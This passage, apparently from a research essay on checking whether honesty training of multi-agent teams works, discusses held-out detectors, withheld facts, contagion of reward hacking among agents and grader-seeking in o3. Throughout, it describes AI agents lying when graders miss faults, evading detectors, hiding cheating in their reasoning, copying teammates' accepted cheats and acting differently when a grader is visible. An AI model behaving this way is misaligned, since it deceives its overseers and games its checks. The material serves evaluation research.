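A large difference between the two columns is evidence that the tester has learned when the grader misses faults. The overall lie rate can hide this difference. If the grader would miss the fault in only 5% of test cases, a tester that lies in all of those cases and no others has an overall lie rate of 5%.

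The test also needs enough cases in which the tester would benefit from lying. If it tells no lies about $n$ independent failing builds, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true lie rate is about $3/n$. Sixty failing builds with no lies can therefore rule out rates above about 5%, and 300 can rule out rates above about 1%. Working builds don't count, since the tester has no reason to lie about them.

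Withheld facts lose their value as a test if the trainer keeps using the results to choose between models. Suppose ten training runs each produce a tester that lies about 5% of failing builds, and the trainer tries each one on 60 failing builds. The chance that at least one has a perfect record is 38%. If the trainer picked that one and reported its score, the
score would be misleading, because the tester was lucky and lies as often as the others. The trainer can avoid this by scoring the chosen model on a second set of cases, unopened until the choice is final.

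### Use a detector that played no part in training

Facts withheld from the grader are scarce, so they can be used to check only some messages, while a detector can score every message. Cundy and Gleave recommend additional held-out monitoring to check whether a model has adapted to the detector used for labelling. Changing the threshold on the same probe is a weak version of this check, because the probe still relies on the same features of the text.

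A second detector helps most if its mistakes differ from the first one's. Cundy and Gleave also built a detector from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into components people can more easily interpret. It was less accurate than their main probe, with an AUC of 0.903 compared with 0.993, but it could still be useful if it catches lies that the probe misses. However, the two detectors had the same training examples and were built on the same model, so they may share blind spots. A monitor that compares the message with the log would probably share fewer with the probe.

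The trainer should run both detectors before and after training. If the training detector's flag rate falls from 45% to 5% while the other detector's falls only from 40% to 35%, the tester has probably learned evasion. If both rates fall sharply, the tester may have become honest, or its evasion may work on both detectors. The trainer needs the withheld facts to tell which.

An agent's written reasoning can provide held-out evidence of dishonesty, but training against that reasoning can make it uninformative. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied this effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, using coding tasks where models could cheat. A monitor could detect cheating by reading the models' reasoning. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward and optimised strongly, the models kept cheating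 but their reasoning no longer revealed the intention. The study became a standard argument against penalising models for their reasoning.

Cundy and Gleave later showed that using a monitor during training does not always lead to evasion, although their detector affected only how examples were labelled. Other later research cast doubt on whether unpenalised reasoning is safe to rely on. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, cites experiments by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which penalising only final actions also led models to conceal cheating in their reasoning, and the concealment carried over to new tasks. An honesty term on messages is a penalty of this kind, so leaving the tester's private reasoning out of the reward may not keep it candid, though it is still sensible.

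A model's reasoning can also omit things that show up in its activations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.8 in training. In about 5% of sampled episodes, a monitor of the model's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. So although reasoning that admits to a lie is strong evidence of dishonesty, the absence of such an admission is only weak evidence of honesty. Agents may also pass information to one another outside the text being checked.

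### Track lie frequency and lie success separately

Agents can lie less often after training and still do more damage, because more of their lies are believed. Suppose a tester misreports 40% of failing builds before training, and the coordinator believes 30% of those lies. After training, the tester misreports 20%, and the coordinator believes 80% of the lies. The tester lies half as often, but its successful lies rise from 12 to 16 per 100 failing builds.

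*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* measures the two quantities separately. If $L_i$ is 1 when the agent lies in conversation $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $S_i$ is 1 when a lie in that conversation would count as successful, then for $n$ conversations in one setting

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\sum_i L_i}{n}, \qquad \text{success} = \frac{\sum_i L_i S_i}{\sum_i L_i}.$$

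The distinction mattered in that study's own training runs, where lies became more successful without becoming more frequent.

The success rate of lies becomes unreliable as agents lie less, because it is calculated only from the lies they still tell. The benchmark has 64 scored cases for each combination of instructions and customer trust, before exclusions. An agent that lies in five of them and succeeds in four has a success rate of 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 96%. If the agent never lies, the rate is undefined. The number of successful lies per 100 opportunities is steadier and closer to what a user of the team cares about.

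How often the tester's lies succeed also depends on the receiver. If the coordinator trained alongside the tester, a higher success rate could mean that the tester lies more skilfully or that the coordinator has become more trusting. To separate these effects, the trainer can pair the old and new testers with a frozen copy of the old coordinator, then repeat the comparison with a frozen copy of the new one.

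### Change partners and tasks

Pairing an agent with new partners can reveal habits that work only within the trained team. For example, a tester and a coordinator may have learned a private convention under which "all tests pass" means that only the quick tests passed. The trained coordinator understands this, but a new one would be misled. The trainer should therefore pair the tester with other coordinators, some trusting and some sceptical, including an earlier version of the trained coordinator and a different model.

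Teammates can also change whether an agent behaves well. Vaid tested this in 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents, using released models with fixed weights. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy the tests. An honest agent could submit the correct program or report the faulty test. In most of the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, often labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

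When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, but seeing accepted cheats increased cheating in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In another, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat serves as both permission and a working example, and that rejecting it removes only the permission. Nobody has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop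 the spread.

Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before the record marked a cheat as accepted. After the same warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted. This is a reason to withhold the "accepted" label until a submission has passed hidden tests.

A test of single agents can miss this change entirely because nothing in the test triggers it. Agents have the same weights and follow the same rule alone and in a team, and only the shared record differs. Vaid's figures show how large the error could be. Suppose 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating in the first round, and an automatic check accepts every cheat. The record will then contain at least one accepted cheat in 69% of teams. If agents cheat 94% of the time when the record contains an accepted cheat and 4% of the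 time when it doesn't, about 66% of them will cheat in the next round, compared with the 7% a solo test would have found.

Cheating also spread without acceptance labels. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Vaid's agents cheated on code tests and were not trained during the experiments, so we can only infer that false reports would spread in the same way. A trainer could test this by adding a teammate's false "pass" to the record, marked as accepted in some runs and rejected in others. The tester's reports could then be compared with those from runs that have only honest entries. If contagion occurs during reinforcement learning, it could be more serious, because copied lies that earn reward would change the weights.

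The choice of model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A good result for one model in one kind of team may not hold for other models or teams.

Testing agents on a new task shows whether a habit extends beyond the situation that produced it. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Testers should therefore give agents new tasks both with and without their earlier conversation.

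Whether the new task looks graded also matters. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. On tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. But when the prompt said its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible, it would do things it otherwise refused to do. A trainer has to test an agent trained with an honesty term under both conditions, because it could show the opposite pattern and be less honest when it doesn't see a grader.

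Good habits can also carry over to new situations. OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, for example by checking whether it admitted uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks of honesty, deception and related behaviour, even though these conversations were only a small share of its training data. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests unrelated to health. These results suggest that honesty training can teach more than narrow responses, but they come from a single model talking to users.

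### Remove the honesty term

An agent that values honest reporting should continue it after the honesty term is removed from the reward, while an agent that reports honestly because a grader rewards it may stop. The trainer can look for this difference in two stages, first by changing what the agent believes about the grader and then by resuming training without the honesty term.

The o3 experiments in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026) offer a method for the first stage. The researchers took versions of o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a task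 it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version sided with the grader much more often, whichever behaviour the grader was supposed to favour. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences on harmless matters of style more closely, though the increase was smaller on some tests and the researchers do not know why. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, the model's behaviour changed little over training. This makes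 it less likely that later versions had simply become better at learning from documents.

The 9% figure is worrying for an honesty grader because a trainer who saw only that condition would conclude that the late version was fairly honest. To check a tester, the trainer could fine-tune one copy on documents stating that a grader still scores reports for honesty, and another on documents stating that reports now count only towards the team's result. A large gap between their lie rates would show that honesty depends on the reward. A small gap is harder to interpret because models sometimes recognise such tests. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

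The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The o3 result shows that training can make a model more responsive to its grader, but a trainer would still have to measure how much this has happened in a particular team.

One explanation for the growth of such traits comes from evolutionary biology. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response $x$ by $1 + \eta A(x)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the advantage $A$ averages zero. If $z(x)$ is 1 for responses that show some trait and 0 for the rest, the share of responses with that trait changes by

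$$\Delta \bar{z} = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, z).$$

This is a simple case of the Price equation, which describes changes in gene frequency under natural selection. A trait spreads if it tends to accompany high reward, even if the reward wasn't meant to encourage it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation to track such unintended traits in language models' outputs and activations. If an honesty grader is always right in training, honest reporting and predicting the grader's verdict have the same covariance with reward.

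Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore one such pressure, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. For example, if 1,000 training attempts were spread evenly over 50 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind could earn reward in at most 20 attempts, while a strategy of working out what the grader rewards could earn it in all 1,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided training is varied enough.

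Honest reporting is also a strategy that works across tasks if every task rewards it. Varied honesty training could strengthen general honesty, general grader-pleasing or both, and OpenAI's results on truthfulness fit an increase in general honesty. Adding more kinds of task under the same honesty grader doesn't show which one agents learned, because it also gives them more practice at predicting that grader. The o3 study did not train a team on honesty, and the hypothesis about varied training rests on a toy model, so applying either to per-agent honesty terms is an inference.

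For the second stage, the trainer sets $w_H$ and $w_D$ to zero in a copy of the team and resumes training on the team reward alone. If the false "pass" still earns 0.3 more than the honest "fail", lying will probably return eventually, and the useful measurement is how quickly. A slow return can be misleading, however. Suppose one adjustable number sets the tester's log-odds of lying, and each update follows the exact gradient of the average reward, $0.4 + 0.3q$. The lie rate $q$ then grows according to

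$$\frac{dq}{dt} = 0.3\,q^2(1-q)^2,$$

where $t$ is training time multiplied by the learning rate. A tester that starts at 0.1% takes about 40 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 5%. The first tester need not be any more committed to honesty, because rare lies simply give training little to reinforce.

The trainer therefore needs a comparison team that starts with the same lie rate but was trained without the honesty term, such as one fine-tuned on honest messages. If the honesty-trained team stays honest longer under the same team reward, its training did more than make lies rare. OpenAI's study of beneficial traits found similar persistence in a single model. The Decoder reports that harmful fine-tuning eroded the trained traits less easily, while the model remained just as responsive to helpful instructions.
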